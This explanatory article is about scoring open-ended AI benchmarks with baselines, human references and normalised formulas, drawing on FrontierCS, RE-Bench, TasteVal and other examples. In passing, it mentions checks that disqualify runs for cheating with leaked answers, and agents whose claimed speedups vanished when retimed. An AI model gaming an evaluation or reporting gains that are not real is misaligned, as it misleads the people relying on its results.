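# Scoring open-ended AI solutions against human best-known results

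## What a grader measures and why it needs anchors

A benchmark for AI systems is a set of tasks with a fixed method for scoring the results. Most benchmarks use tasks with a known right answer, so a model's score is the share of tasks it gets right. But much of the work in engineering and computer science involves problems with no known best answer. Nobody knows the tightest packing for a large pile of irregular shapes, or the fastest possible program for most jobs, but anyone can measure two packings or time two programs to see which is better. As leading models came close to perfect scores on the older tests, researchers began to build benchmarks out of packing, scheduling and optimisation problems instead.

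In an open-ended task, the best possible answer is unknown or out of reach, but a program can check and measure the answers submitted. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collects 156 such tasks from across computer science. It also requires that fresh instances can be generated from each problem statement, so that a model cannot have memorised the ones it is given.

A grader, the program that scores solutions, works in two steps. In the FrontierCS task of packing polyominoes, which are shapes made of unit squares joined edge to edge, as in Tetris, the model writes a packing program and the grader runs it. The grader first applies a validity check, a pass-or-fail test that a solution must clear before its quality counts. Here it checks whether any pieces overlap or stick out of the grid, and a single fault means a score of zero. If the packing is valid, the grader then computes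 the raw metric, which measures the quality of a solution in its own units. For this task, the metric is density, the share of the grid that the pieces cover. On one instance, a human expert and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, both produced valid packings, with densities of 87% and 47% respectively.

The validity check often includes limits on time and memory, and a quantity that is only a limit in one task can be the metric in another. Most of the FrontierCS contest problems only limit running time, so a program that takes half the permitted time earns nothing extra, but a FrontierCS task on rewriting code for graphics processors is scored on it. Some graders measure performance but report only a pass or a fail. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) describe a task in which an AI agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the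 new query and passes it if the time is below a threshold, so a query just under the threshold and one ten times faster get the same mark. They found 18 tasks of this kind among the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work.

A validity check can also guard against cheating. Wang, Feng and colleagues built the TRACES benchmark from real-world research problems (*Apodex Discovery*, 2026). A run that fails its check for leaked answers is disqualified, however good the result.

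### Why raw values do not average

A benchmark needs one number per model, and the obvious way to get one is to average the raw metrics. Three FrontierCS tasks are enough to show why that fails. In Permutation Guess, a program must identify a hidden ordering of 1,000 numbers by submitting guesses and learning how many positions are right, and the metric is the number of guesses, or queries. The polyomino task yields a density between 0 and 1. A poker task yields the average profit per hand against a fixed opponent. Suppose two models get the following results, which are invented:

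| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation Guess, queries (fewer is better) | 7,000 | 6,900 |
| Polyomino packing, density (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Poker, profit per hand (higher is better) | 14 | 9 |

The plain averages, about 2,338 for Model A and 2,303 for Model B, are meaningless because a low number is good in the first row and bad in the other two. Giving the queries a minus sign fixes the direction. The averages become −2,328 and −2,297, and Model B wins because it saves 100 queries in 7,000, while its far worse packing and poker results barely affect the average. The winner also depends on the units, and there is no natural choice of units. Model A would win if queries were counted in thousands.

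Tasks that share a unit can have the same trouble. Dong and colleagues found that contest scores on a single problem in ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, span four orders of magnitude.

### Four points on one line

So before averaging, the grader has to convert each raw value to a position on a common scale, and a scale needs fixed points. On a test with right answers, the correct answer sets the top of the scale, but an open-ended task has no correct answer. A density of 87%, for example, can't be called good or bad until it is compared with another value. The values that a scoring rule uses for this comparison are its anchors.

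Four values are candidates, and another FrontierCS task shows them well. The task is to fit a number of unit squares, tilted if need be, into the smallest possible square container. For ten squares the line looks like this, with the side of the container as the raw metric:

```
worse                                                  better

4.000 ------------- 3.707 ----------------------- 3.162
naive baseline      human reference               proven bound
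                    and best known result
```

The naive baseline is the result of a trivial method or of a supplied starting solution. Here, lining the squares up in rows takes a container of side 4. The human reference is the human result that anchors the scoring rule, in this case a cleverer packing of side 3.707. The best known result is the best that anyone has achieved so far. The proven bound is a limit that no solution can pass. The side can never be less than the square root of ten, about 3.162, because ten unit squares cover an area of ten. A solution that reaches the proven bound, or even comes close to it, may not exist.

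The human reference and the best known result can differ, although for ten squares they are the same packing. The benchmark's designers choose the human reference, whereas the best known result is the best solution anyone has found so far, and it can change after the benchmark is published. When Dong and colleagues re-scored ALE-Bench, they set the reference at the median human contestant. In their own proposed design, they call for a reference "near the best known solution", a requirement that only makes sense if the two can differ.

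In the square-packing task, the reference can be worse than the naive baseline. Mang and colleagues have the best human packings only up to 100 squares. For larger numbers, they build the reference by putting together four copies of the reference packing for a quarter as many squares, rounded up. For 625 squares, this leads to 157 and then to 40, so the reference has four times the side of the best packing of 40. By the area argument, that side is at least 4 × √40, or about 25.3. But 625 is 25 × 25, so the naive baseline of plain rows fills a container of side 25 with no gaps, which is both the best known result and the proven bound. The grid still gets full marks, because a separate clause of the scoring rule gives them to any packing that reaches the bound.

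Some benchmarks describe their upper anchor differently. Wang and colleagues place each outcome on a scale from a trivial baseline to "the best attainable result". That result is clear enough when the task is to predict a hidden fact, but nobody knows it for a packing, so something else has to serve as the upper anchor.

### The general formula

With a baseline and a reference in hand, the usual rule is

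score = clamp((value − baseline) / (reference − baseline), 0, 1)

where "value" is the raw metric of the submitted solution. The fraction is the part of the distance from baseline to reference that the solution has covered. The clamp leaves it alone between 0 and 1, raises anything below to 0 and cuts anything above to 1. Many benchmarks multiply by 100 to get a mark out of a hundred. An invalid solution never reaches the formula; Dong and colleagues write this as a factor in front, equal to 1 for a valid solution and 0 for any other.

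When lower is better, the rule becomes

score = clamp((baseline − value) / (baseline − reference), 0, 1)

This is the same fraction with the signs of the numerator and denominator reversed, which keeps the differences positive. In Permutation Guess, the baseline is a simple search strategy that needs about 10,000 queries, and the reference is a human expert's method that needs about 6,000. Model A's 7,000 queries give (10,000 − 7,000) / (10,000 − 6,000) = 0.75, and Model B's 6,900 give 0.775. The 100-query saving that decided the raw average now adds 0.025 to Model B's score.

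The formula also removes units. Switching from seconds to minutes, or counting from a different zero, changes all three quantities in the same way. The shift cancels in each subtraction and the conversion factor cancels in the division, leaving a pure number, the normalised score. The drawback is that two of the three quantities behind every score are anchors that don't depend on the submission, and the distance between them determines how much improvement is needed to raise the score. With 4,000 queries between the anchors, raising the score by 0.01 requires saving 40 queries. If the expert's method had needed 9,000 queries, the anchors would be 1,000 apart and the same increase would require saving 10.

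### A worked case: Treasure Packing

One FrontierCS task uses the formula unchanged. It began as a problem in the NSA Challenge, a three-hour programming contest in May 2024. According to the contest-hosting site Kattis (2024), the contest ranked entrants by the sum of their partial-credit scores. In the original statement, Kattis' *Treasure Packing*, a hero robbing a dragon has one bag that holds 25 litres and 20 kilograms. There are twelve kinds of treasure, each with its own value, mass and volume, and the hero wants the most valuable load the bag can carry.

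In the FrontierCS version there can be up to 10,000 items of each kind, giving about 10⁴⁸ combinations before the limits on mass and volume rule any out. The program has one second to run. An optimum exists, but Mang and colleagues note that programs generally can't find it exactly in that time on large cases, which is the sense in which the task is open-ended. A simple greedy program supplies the baseline. The reference is an improved version of the program that won the contest. It mixes greedy choice with random changes and keeps improving its load until the second is up.

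Mang and colleagues do not report the raw values, so the ones below are invented. Suppose the greedy program packs treasure worth 800,000 on one test case and the reference program packs treasure worth 1,000,000.

| Submitted load (invented) | Fraction before clamping | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150,000, but one kilogram too heavy | none: invalid | 0 |
| 790,000 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 800,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 948,000 | 0.74 | 74 |
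| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,020,000 | 1.10 | 100 |

GPT-5 scored 74 on the real task. Its program made a greedy first pass and then ran a branch-and-bound search, which tries item counts one kind at a time and drops any line that cannot beat the best load so far. The score means that the program closed 74% of the gap between the greedy and expert results. On the invented figures, that would be a load of 948,000, which is 94.8% of the reference load, not 74%. If greedy had packed 980,000, the same score would mean a load of 994,800, so readers can't work out the load's value from the score alone.

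The published score also covers more than one bag. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 20 test cases for the task, and GPT-5 earned points on every one. The total would be the same whether it scored 74 on every case or 50 on half of them and 98 on the rest.

Three of the six rows get a zero, each for a different reason, and the last two get the same full mark although one load is worth more. A grader can avoid losing this information by reporting more than the score. Frontier-CS's *CONTRIBUTING.md*, the guide for people who add problems to the benchmark, shows how a grader can print the raw value and an unbounded ratio beside the ordinary ratio.

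### Two older roots

The fraction inside the clamp is older than language models. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) used it to compare learning programs across 55 Atari 2600 video games, each of which keeps score in its own way. The paper subtracted a minimum from each score and divided by the distance from that minimum to a maximum. In one version, the minimum and maximum were the worst and best results of 37 mindless players, such as one that pressed buttons at random. In the game Zaxxon, the best mindless player scored 2 points and one learning method scored 3,365, for a normalised score of nearly 1,700. Because scores were not clamped, that one game made the method look far better than its rivals on average.

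Bellemare and colleagues also considered using human scores as anchors, but warned that people often play without trying to maximise the score. Three years later, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used human scores to evaluate DQN, a program that learned the games from the pixels on the screen. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the formula: 100 × (DQN score − random play score) / (human score − random play score). Random play scores 0% and a professional human games tester scores 100%, a level that *GDI* (2021) and other later work judged to be far below the best human players. This scale also has no upper limit. In Pong, Mnih and colleagues list −20.7 for random play and 9.3 for the tester, so a perfect 21 becomes 139%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*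 (2026) still normalises results in 26 games by fixed scores for random play and a professional human, but its human score for Pong is 14.6, so the same perfect score becomes 118%.

Researchers in automated planning, where programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, have scored plans without subtracting a baseline. Under the International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for 2008, a planner had 30 minutes per problem, and its score was the cost of the best plan divided by the cost of its own. If the best plan has a cost of 100, a plan with a cost of 125 scores 0.8, and any valid plan scores above zero. The main track for good but not necessarily optimal plans had 270 problems worth up to one point each. The winner, LAMA, scored 235.58 and a baseline planner scored 175.73, according to the competition's results poster (International Planning Competition, 2008).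 Setting the baseline planner's score to zero would have made that margin look much larger.

The upper anchor also differs. Where the organisers of the International Planning Competition could not find the optimum, they used the best known plan, whether a competitor or they themselves had found it. A plan that beat the reference became the new reference, so no planner could score above 1. This also meant that earlier scores could fall. After the contest, the organisers released updated results with better reference plans for some problems, and the planners' scores fell although their plans had not changed.

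## The naive baseline and where zero lies

The planning competition used a ratio score, which divides a solution's raw metric by the reference's, or the reverse when lower is better, without subtracting a baseline. Suppose a greedy program packs a load worth 90, an agent's program packs one worth 95, and the best known load is worth 100. The agent's ratio score is 95/100, or 0.95, but the greedy program would already score 0.90. The agent's normalised score is (95 − 90) / (100 − 90), or 0.5, because it closed half the gap between the greedy load and the best known one.

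A ratio score has a zero too. It lies where the raw metric itself is zero, which here means an empty bag. No sensible program comes near that, so the ratio scores crowd together at the top of the scale:

| Value of the load | Ratio score | Normalised score, before clamping |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| 90 (greedy) | 0.90 | 0 |
| 91 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 100 (best known) | 1.00 | 1.0 |

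On a single task, both scores rank solutions in the same order. Averages over several tasks can rank them differently, because subtracting the baseline changes how much each task counts. Going from 91 to 99 adds 0.08 to the ratio score and 0.8 to the normalised score. On a second task with a baseline of 20 and a reference of 100, the same eight-unit gain would add 0.08 to the ratio score but 0.1 to the normalised score.

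*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) scored the same runs both ways. Its 30 tasks come from published machine-learning projects. An agent adjusts hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a researcher normally chooses before training. The agent sees the result of a baseline configuration and then gets five attempts, of which the last counts. The upper anchor is the project's reported result.

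| Method | Ratio score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.6% | −0.034 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.1% | 0.175 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 70.4% | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.5% | 0.407 |

Random search, which picks settings blindly, did slightly worse on average than the unchanged baseline according to the normalised score, even though its ratio was 62.6%. Kimi-2.6 is just ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the ratio but clearly behind it once the baseline is subtracted.

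A ratio also depends on where the raw metric has its zero. *OR-License* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems from business, divides the agent's result by an expert's, which only works if both are positive. Two of its tasks measure the return on an investment, which can be negative, so the benchmark adds 1 to each return to get the final value of each unit invested, and compares those values. If an agent earned 5% and the expert 10%, the ratio would be 1.05/1.10, or about 0.95, whereas dividing the returns themselves would give 0.5. With a baseline of no return, the normalised score is 0.5 either way. The ratio does have the advantage that nobody has to choose a baseline.

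### What designers place at zero

Mang and colleagues use a trivial method as the baseline, such as the greedy packer or the simple search in Permutation Guess. A score of zero means that the model's program was no better than the simplest approach that works. Some tasks have baselines that are harder to beat than others. In the Atari games, the baseline was random play, which involves no method at all.

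When an agent starts from existing work, that work can be the baseline. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an agent improves a starting artefact within a time budget, and the baseline maps to 0%. This zero means no net progress, and an agent can get it by returning the files unchanged. It is a poor measure of absolute quality, because the starting code may be crude or already well tuned.

The same starting point can also give a different result when it is trained for longer. In their main experiment, Huai and colleagues gave each run about 10% of the original project's training budget. When they repeated it with the full budget, the ratio score of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small open model, rose from 64.1% to 78.6%. But the baseline had also trained for longer, and the share of tasks on which the model beat it fell from 54.4% to 50.0%.

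Zero can also be set much lower, at the expected score of a model with no information about the task. If the task is to choose the better of two answers, that score is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The metric alone determines this score, so it doesn't depend on the quality of anyone's code.

Designers can also set zero at the worst result among the agents they tested, so a score of zero only means last place in that group. Suppose three agents get 40, 60 and 80 on a task with a reference of 100. With zero at 40, they score 0, 0.33 and 0.67. If a fourth agent then gets 0, the first three agents' scores rise to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 even though their results have not changed. *InnoGym* (2025) uses a steadier version for three operations research contests with published rankings. It builds its scale from the best and worst known entries on the public leaderboards, so testing another weak model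 does not move the bottom of the scale.

On some benchmarks, a score of zero can represent a fairly strong result. In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask agents to invent machine-learning methods, then score these against at least three strong human-designed ones. The worst human-designed method gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. Each task tests the agent's method in several settings and combines the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a zero in one setting makes the whole task zero. When Dong and colleagues re-scored MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle data-science competitions, they put zero at the median submission, so half of the human entrants would have scored zero.

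### What a floor at zero hides

Most of these scales give zero to everything below the baseline, so in Treasure Packing a load slightly worse than the greedy one gets the same mark as a load too heavy for the bag. This floor had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Mang and colleagues found that it often wrote programs that ran within the limits and produced valid output. On the 107 problems adapted from programming contests, most of these working programs scored zero because they did worse than the trivial baseline. With one attempt per problem, the model averaged 5.84 out of 100, the lowest of the nine models tested. It scored above zero on 30 problems. Grok 4, from xAI, did so on only 16 but averaged 13.67 because its successes scored far higher.

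One argument for the floor is that a packing program worse than a greedy loop has little practical use, and Mang and colleagues conclude that working code is not enough on open-ended tasks. But the floor gives the same score to a model that writes weak programs and one whose programs crash, and a developer would fix those two problems differently.

The simplest alternative is to allow negative scores. *IDA-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on data analysis, measures how much of the gap between a baseline and the theoretical optimum an agent has closed. A score of −0.2 means the result was worse than the baseline by a fifth of that gap. The benchmark also reports how many scores are above −5%, a count that includes near misses as well as successes.

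Without a lower limit, one terrible run can outweigh many good ones. Huai and colleagues limit their scores to between −1 and 1, but bad runs can still lower an average substantially. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored −1 on both graph-learning tasks, which lowered its average over the 30 tasks by 0.067, to 0.080.

Negative scores also make it harder to decide what an invalid submission should get. If it gets zero, an agent does better by submitting nothing than by submitting a valid solution with a negative score. *IDA-Bench* averages scores only over runs with a valid submission, which avoids this problem but leaves out the failures.

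### Three anchors: AI4AI-Bench

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, keep all scores between 0 and 1 and place the baseline above zero. In each of ten tasks, an agent has four hours on one graphics processor to improve the training algorithm in a research repository. The benchmark then runs the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator that the agent never sees measures the resulting model. The scale has three anchors:

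- **0** is the result of an uninformative model, one that knows nothing about the task.
- **0.1** is the result of the algorithm that the repository ships with, run under the same conditions as the agent's code.
- **1.0** is the optimum, the best value that the metric allows, such as a success rate of 100%.

The formula has one branch on each side of the shipped algorithm. If the result is no better than the shipped one,

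score = 0.1 × (value − uninformative) / (shipped − uninformative)

and if it is better,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (value − shipped) / (optimum − shipped)

The grader clamps the score to the range from 0 to 1 and gives 0 to an agent that returns no model. For metrics where lower is better, it first flips the sign of the values, and for perplexity it also takes logarithms.

One of the tasks is to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The uninformative result is 50, the shipped algorithm gets 74.9 and the optimum is 100. Four results show how the formula works:

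| Result | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3 (Claude Sonnet 5) | below 50, so clamped | 0 |
| 71.6 (Claude Opus 5, low effort) | 0.1 × 21.6/24.9 | 0.087 |
| 74.9 (shipped algorithm) | 0.1 × 24.9/24.9 | 0.1 |
| 77.1 (Claude Opus 5, medium effort) | 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.2/25.1 | 0.179 |

Another task shows how far apart the possible zeros can be. A small language model has to learn Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A model that knows nothing solves none of the 512 test boards, the starting model solves 60, and after training with the shipped algorithm it solves 87. Returning the starting model untrained would score 0.069. If the zero were set at the shipped algorithm instead, the starting model would score the same as a model that solves no boards.

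Chi and colleagues had two reasons for wanting scores to vary below the baseline. A pass-or-fail result hides the difference between failing narrowly and failing completely. They also see the benchmark as a place to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the higher-scoring ones are reinforced. If all attempts below the baseline get the same score, the model can't learn from the differences between them.

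The evaluation covered six systems at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166. Returning the repository unchanged would score about 0.1 on every task, so the average attempt gained only about 0.066 over making no changes. Four configurations averaged less than 0.1. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the repository's original algorithms to the optimum.

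Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1. In 19 of these the agent returned no usable model, and in the other 105 it returned a working model that was worse than the shipped algorithm's. With a floor at the baseline, all 124 would have scored zero.

The extra detail is fairly limited, though. Most of the 105 scores lie between 0.09 and 0.1, partly because the range below the baseline has only a tenth of the scale. In the reward-model task, one more point on the metric raises the score by 0.004 below the baseline and by 0.036 above it. Training is also partly random, so some attempts that scored just under 0.1 may be no worse than a second run of the shipped code.

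### When the baseline is close to the reference

When the top of the scale is a theoretical optimum, it is far above the baseline in all ten of these tasks. A human reference can be much closer to the baseline, and dividing by a very small gap produces enormous scores.

SWE-fficiency is a benchmark in which models speed up real software, with the original code as the baseline and an expert's improvement as the reference. In one extreme case, the expert's speedup was only 1.001, or a tenth of a percent. Dong and colleagues divide the logarithm of the model's speedup by the logarithm of the expert's, so matching the expert scores 1 on every task. On this task, a model that made the code 1% faster would score about 10, and one that doubled its speed would score 693. Dong and colleagues found that without a cap, this single task would account for a third of the benchmark's score. Subtracting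 the baseline and dividing by the expert's gain, without logarithms, would not help, since doubling the speed would then score 1,000.

The same thing happened with the Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), an improved version of DQN raised the score on Double Dunk, a basketball game, from 17% to 397% of the distance between random play and the human tester. This alone added nearly 8 percentage points to the average over 49 games. Humans are barely better than random at Double Dunk. In a variant of the test that starts from positions in human play, random play scores −16.0 and the human −14.4, so each point in the game changes the result by 62.5 percentage points.

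*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) warned that tiny score differences on some games could turn into hundreds of percent. It therefore divided the difference between a new agent and an earlier one by the distance from random play to either the human or the earlier agent, whichever scored higher. With the Double Dunk anchors above, if the earlier agent scored −6 and the new one −2, the 4-point improvement would be 250% of the human gap of 1.6 but only 40% of the earlier agent's distance of 10 from random play.

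Dong and colleagues propose two other remedies. One is to leave out tasks whose reference barely beats the baseline. In re-scoring SWE-fficiency, they kept the 430 of 498 tasks on which the expert's speedup was at least 1.2. This avoids the distortion but excludes the tasks on which experts found little to improve, where a large speedup by a model would be most surprising. The other remedy is to cap each task's score at 3, so no task can add more than 3/430, or about 0.007, to the average. The task's own score is still distorted, however. On the task with the 1.001 speedup, a model would reach the cap by making the code 0.3% faster, and doubling the code's speed would earn nothing more.

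## Which human result serves as the reference

Any human result can serve as the upper anchor, so what a score means depends on whose result the designers chose and how much effort went into it. A model scores 1 by matching that result. This takes almost no work on the SWE-fficiency task where the expert gained a tenth of a percent, but matching the best human packing of ten squares takes a clever idea.

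### From a median contestant to a published record

If people have already competed on a task, the designers can use the contest results as the reference. Dong and colleagues chose the median contestant for ALE-Bench, which requires no new data once the standings are public. A score of 1 then means that the model did as well as the median contestant. How impressive that is depends on who entered and how many of them gave up early.

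When there is no contest to draw on, designers can pay an expert to work on the task for a few hours. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, priced skilled work on speeding up model training at $150 an hour, so an eight-hour attempt would cost $1,200. A score of 1 then means that the model matched what one specialist achieved in a working day, and a second day might have produced a much better result.

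The task's author can also supply the reference. Authors know their own problem well and have no deadline. Many solve the task anyway to check that it works, so supplying a reference takes little extra work. A score of 1 means the model matched one well-prepared person, but nobody knows how that person compares with other experts.

Hiring several experts for each task and keeping the best result gives a higher reference, at several times the price. How much higher depends on the number of experts. If one expert in ten would reach a certain result, the chance that the reference is at least that good is 10% with one expert, 27% with three, and 92% with 24. The phrase "the best expert" is therefore vague unless the reader knows how many experts tried.

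A contest winner is the best of a usually large group, and the benchmark's designers don't have to pay for the result. But the winner may have worked in a hurry. The contest behind Treasure Packing, for example, lasted three hours. The reference for that problem improves on the winning program, so a solution must beat the winning entry to score 1.

The strongest candidate is the best published result, which is easy to look up but may have taken decades of work to reach. A score of 1 means the model has done as well as anyone who has published on the problem.

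The NanoGPT speedrun gives an idea of how much work it takes to improve a record. In this public challenge, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. After interviewing two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,400, though the estimate is very uncertain. A record also need not be a human result. As of April 2026, the challenge's public history credited four recent contributions to AI agents, according to METR (2026).

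### RE-Bench and the time budget

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, used two kinds of human result on one scale. Its seven environments are problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as making a program for graphics processors run faster. In each, the supplied starting solution scores 0, and a strong solution prepared by the environment's author scores 1. METR also had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts, and scored these the same way as the AI agents' attempts.

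The reference was demanding for the experts. Of their 71 attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference, so a typical expert with a working day scored below 1. If METR had used the median expert attempt as the reference instead, every agent's score would have been higher for the same work.

Whether human experts or the AI agents of 2024 scored higher depended on how much time they had. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The same agents could therefore look superhuman or appear to be at half the human level, depending on the time limit used for the human reference.

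METR suggests that this pattern may arise because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so they use those up quickly and stall while people go on finding others. METR turned the crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget in dollars at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the human is better value above it.

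METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun with six agent runs that started from the 78th record. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had the lowest horizons because their apparent gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again. The cost of human work on the task is hard to estimate, but METR expects an error in that estimate to affect all the agents' horizons similarly, so the comparison between agents is more reliable than the dollar figures.

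Agents have since improved a great deal on RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles METR's later run logs, which record each attempt as a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 62% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 97%. These pass rates do not show how far the best attempts exceeded the pass mark.

### TasteVal and the best of a few experts

An expert reference for current models has to come from more than a day's work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave people and models the same budget for each of eight machine-learning research tasks: 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU, within 120 hours of wall-clock time. They keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them.

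The benchmark measures how well a researcher chooses experiments and learns from the results. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, the model or person under test only describes each experiment. A separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The agent is not told whether it is working for a human or a model.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the reference. With 24 experts spread over eight tasks, each reference is on average the best result from three people, which is much easier to beat than the best from 24.

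The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, whereas those in RE-Bench could consult language models. Experts with and without AI help are different references, and benchmarks that report only "human experts" do not distinguish them.

The same runs yield two scores. The performance multiplier is an uncapped normalised score, with a deliberately weak submission at 0 and the best expert at 1. The compute multiplier compares the computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the compute multiplier is 2.

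| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Opus 5.5 looks more than twice as good as the experts in the first column and slightly better in the second. Both results can hold if the last hours of a run add little, because a researcher who finishes slightly ahead may have passed the other's final result long before. With only eight tasks, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the compute multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37 for Opus 5.5 and 0.77 to 3.02 for GPT-6 Astra, so Astra may be no more efficient than the experts.

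The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one way. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six runs per model on each task but used only the best human attempt. Averaging the human attempts too would have lowered the reference and increased the models' lead.

Comparing costs leads to the same conclusion. An expert run cost $9,123 on average, mostly salary, so the 24 runs together cost about $219,000. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282. For the cost of one expert run, a lab could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best submission. Jaffe and Sherburn found that on four tasks Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money. METR's expenditure horizon does not exist for such tasks, because the curves for Opus 5.5 and the experts never cross.

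However, the experts may not have been at their best in an unfamiliar set-up. A monitor checked every experiment description before the coding agent saw it, and rejected 5.6 per expert run, compared with 0.5 per Opus 5.5 run. Most of the experts' rejected descriptions left out necessary details. Their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, which suggests they were still learning how to work with the agent. But rejections used no computing time, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not see them as clear evidence that the set-up held people back.

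A human reference is also valid only for the conditions in which people produced it. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data from the models. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. No expert had attempted this harder version, so the 0.54 comes from comparing a model that could not see its scores with people who could, and it probably understates the model's relative ability.

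Once models overtake the experts, the human reference becomes less useful for telling them apart. A model that passes the expert's final result after ten hours gets the same compute multiplier whether it then stops improving or goes much further. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into a multiplier relative to the experts. If a model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, the model's multiplier is 2.6. The headline figure of 2.30 for Opus 5.5 comes from such a comparison.

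### Two kinds of reference in the Endless Exam

In mathematics, published records are easy to find and often very hard to beat. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) asks models for mathematical constructions, objects that must obey a rule and be as large, or sometimes as small, as possible. Its 69 instances come from 14 families of problems, and as far as Zhang knows, nobody has found the optimum for any of them.

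In one instance, the goal is to build a network with as many points as possible, where each point has at most four connections and no two points are more than five steps apart. The record is 364 points. GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, submitted a valid network of 203 points and scored 203/364, or about 0.56. Every instance uses an uncapped ratio like this one. The overall score is 100 times the average ratio, so a model that matched every reference would get 100.

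Only 30 of the 69 references are published records. Zhang's own algorithms produced the other 39, usually by taking the better result from a known mathematical method and a ten-second computer search. On those 39 instances, a ratio of 1 means only that the model matched Zhang's algorithms.

Some of these references are weaker than published work. One task is to build a large code, a set of strings that a receiver can tell apart even when the channel confuses certain symbols. Zhang's algorithm multiplied together several small codes, one of which had 107 words, although the literature contains a version with 108. With tools, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 1.009, which is 108/107, the same gain that substituting the published 108-word code would give.

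The reference also depends on how long the search runs. The goal in the Heilbronn problem is to place a given number of points in a square or triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. When Zhang ran the search for ten minutes instead of ten seconds, the references for six Heilbronn instances roughly doubled on average. Using the longer search would have cut the models' ratios on those instances by about half.

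Three models also took the exam with code execution and web access:

| | 30 published records | 39 other references | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 0.76 | 1.04 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with tools | 0.961 | 1.37 | 119.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 0.998 | 1.76 | 143.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with tools | 0.985 | 2.43 | 180.1 |

No model beat any of the 30 human records, so an overall score of 180 does not mean a result 80% better than those records. The overall score is a weighted average of the two middle columns. For Opus 5.5 it is 100 × (30 × 0.985 + 39 × 2.43) / 69, or about 180, and for Astra it is 100 × (30 × 0.998 + 39 × 1.76) / 69, or about 143. Everything above 100 comes from the 39 references that Zhang's algorithms produced. Astra did better on the human records, matching 29 of them while Opus 5.5 matched 23, but Opus 5.5 has a much higher overall score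 because it did better against the algorithms' references.

Much of that lead comes from one instance. The task is to find as many strings of 64 symbols as possible, each 0, 1 or 2, such that any three strings all differ from one another in at least one position. The reference has 19,683 strings. Astra found 177,147, for a ratio of 9, and Opus 5.5 found 531,441, for a ratio of 27. This instance adds 39 points to Opus 5.5's overall score and 13 to Astra's. Without it, Opus 5.5 would score 143 and Astra 132. Zhang's program built the reference from a library of codes that included one GPT-6 Astra had found, so the reference is not purely the work of an algorithm either.

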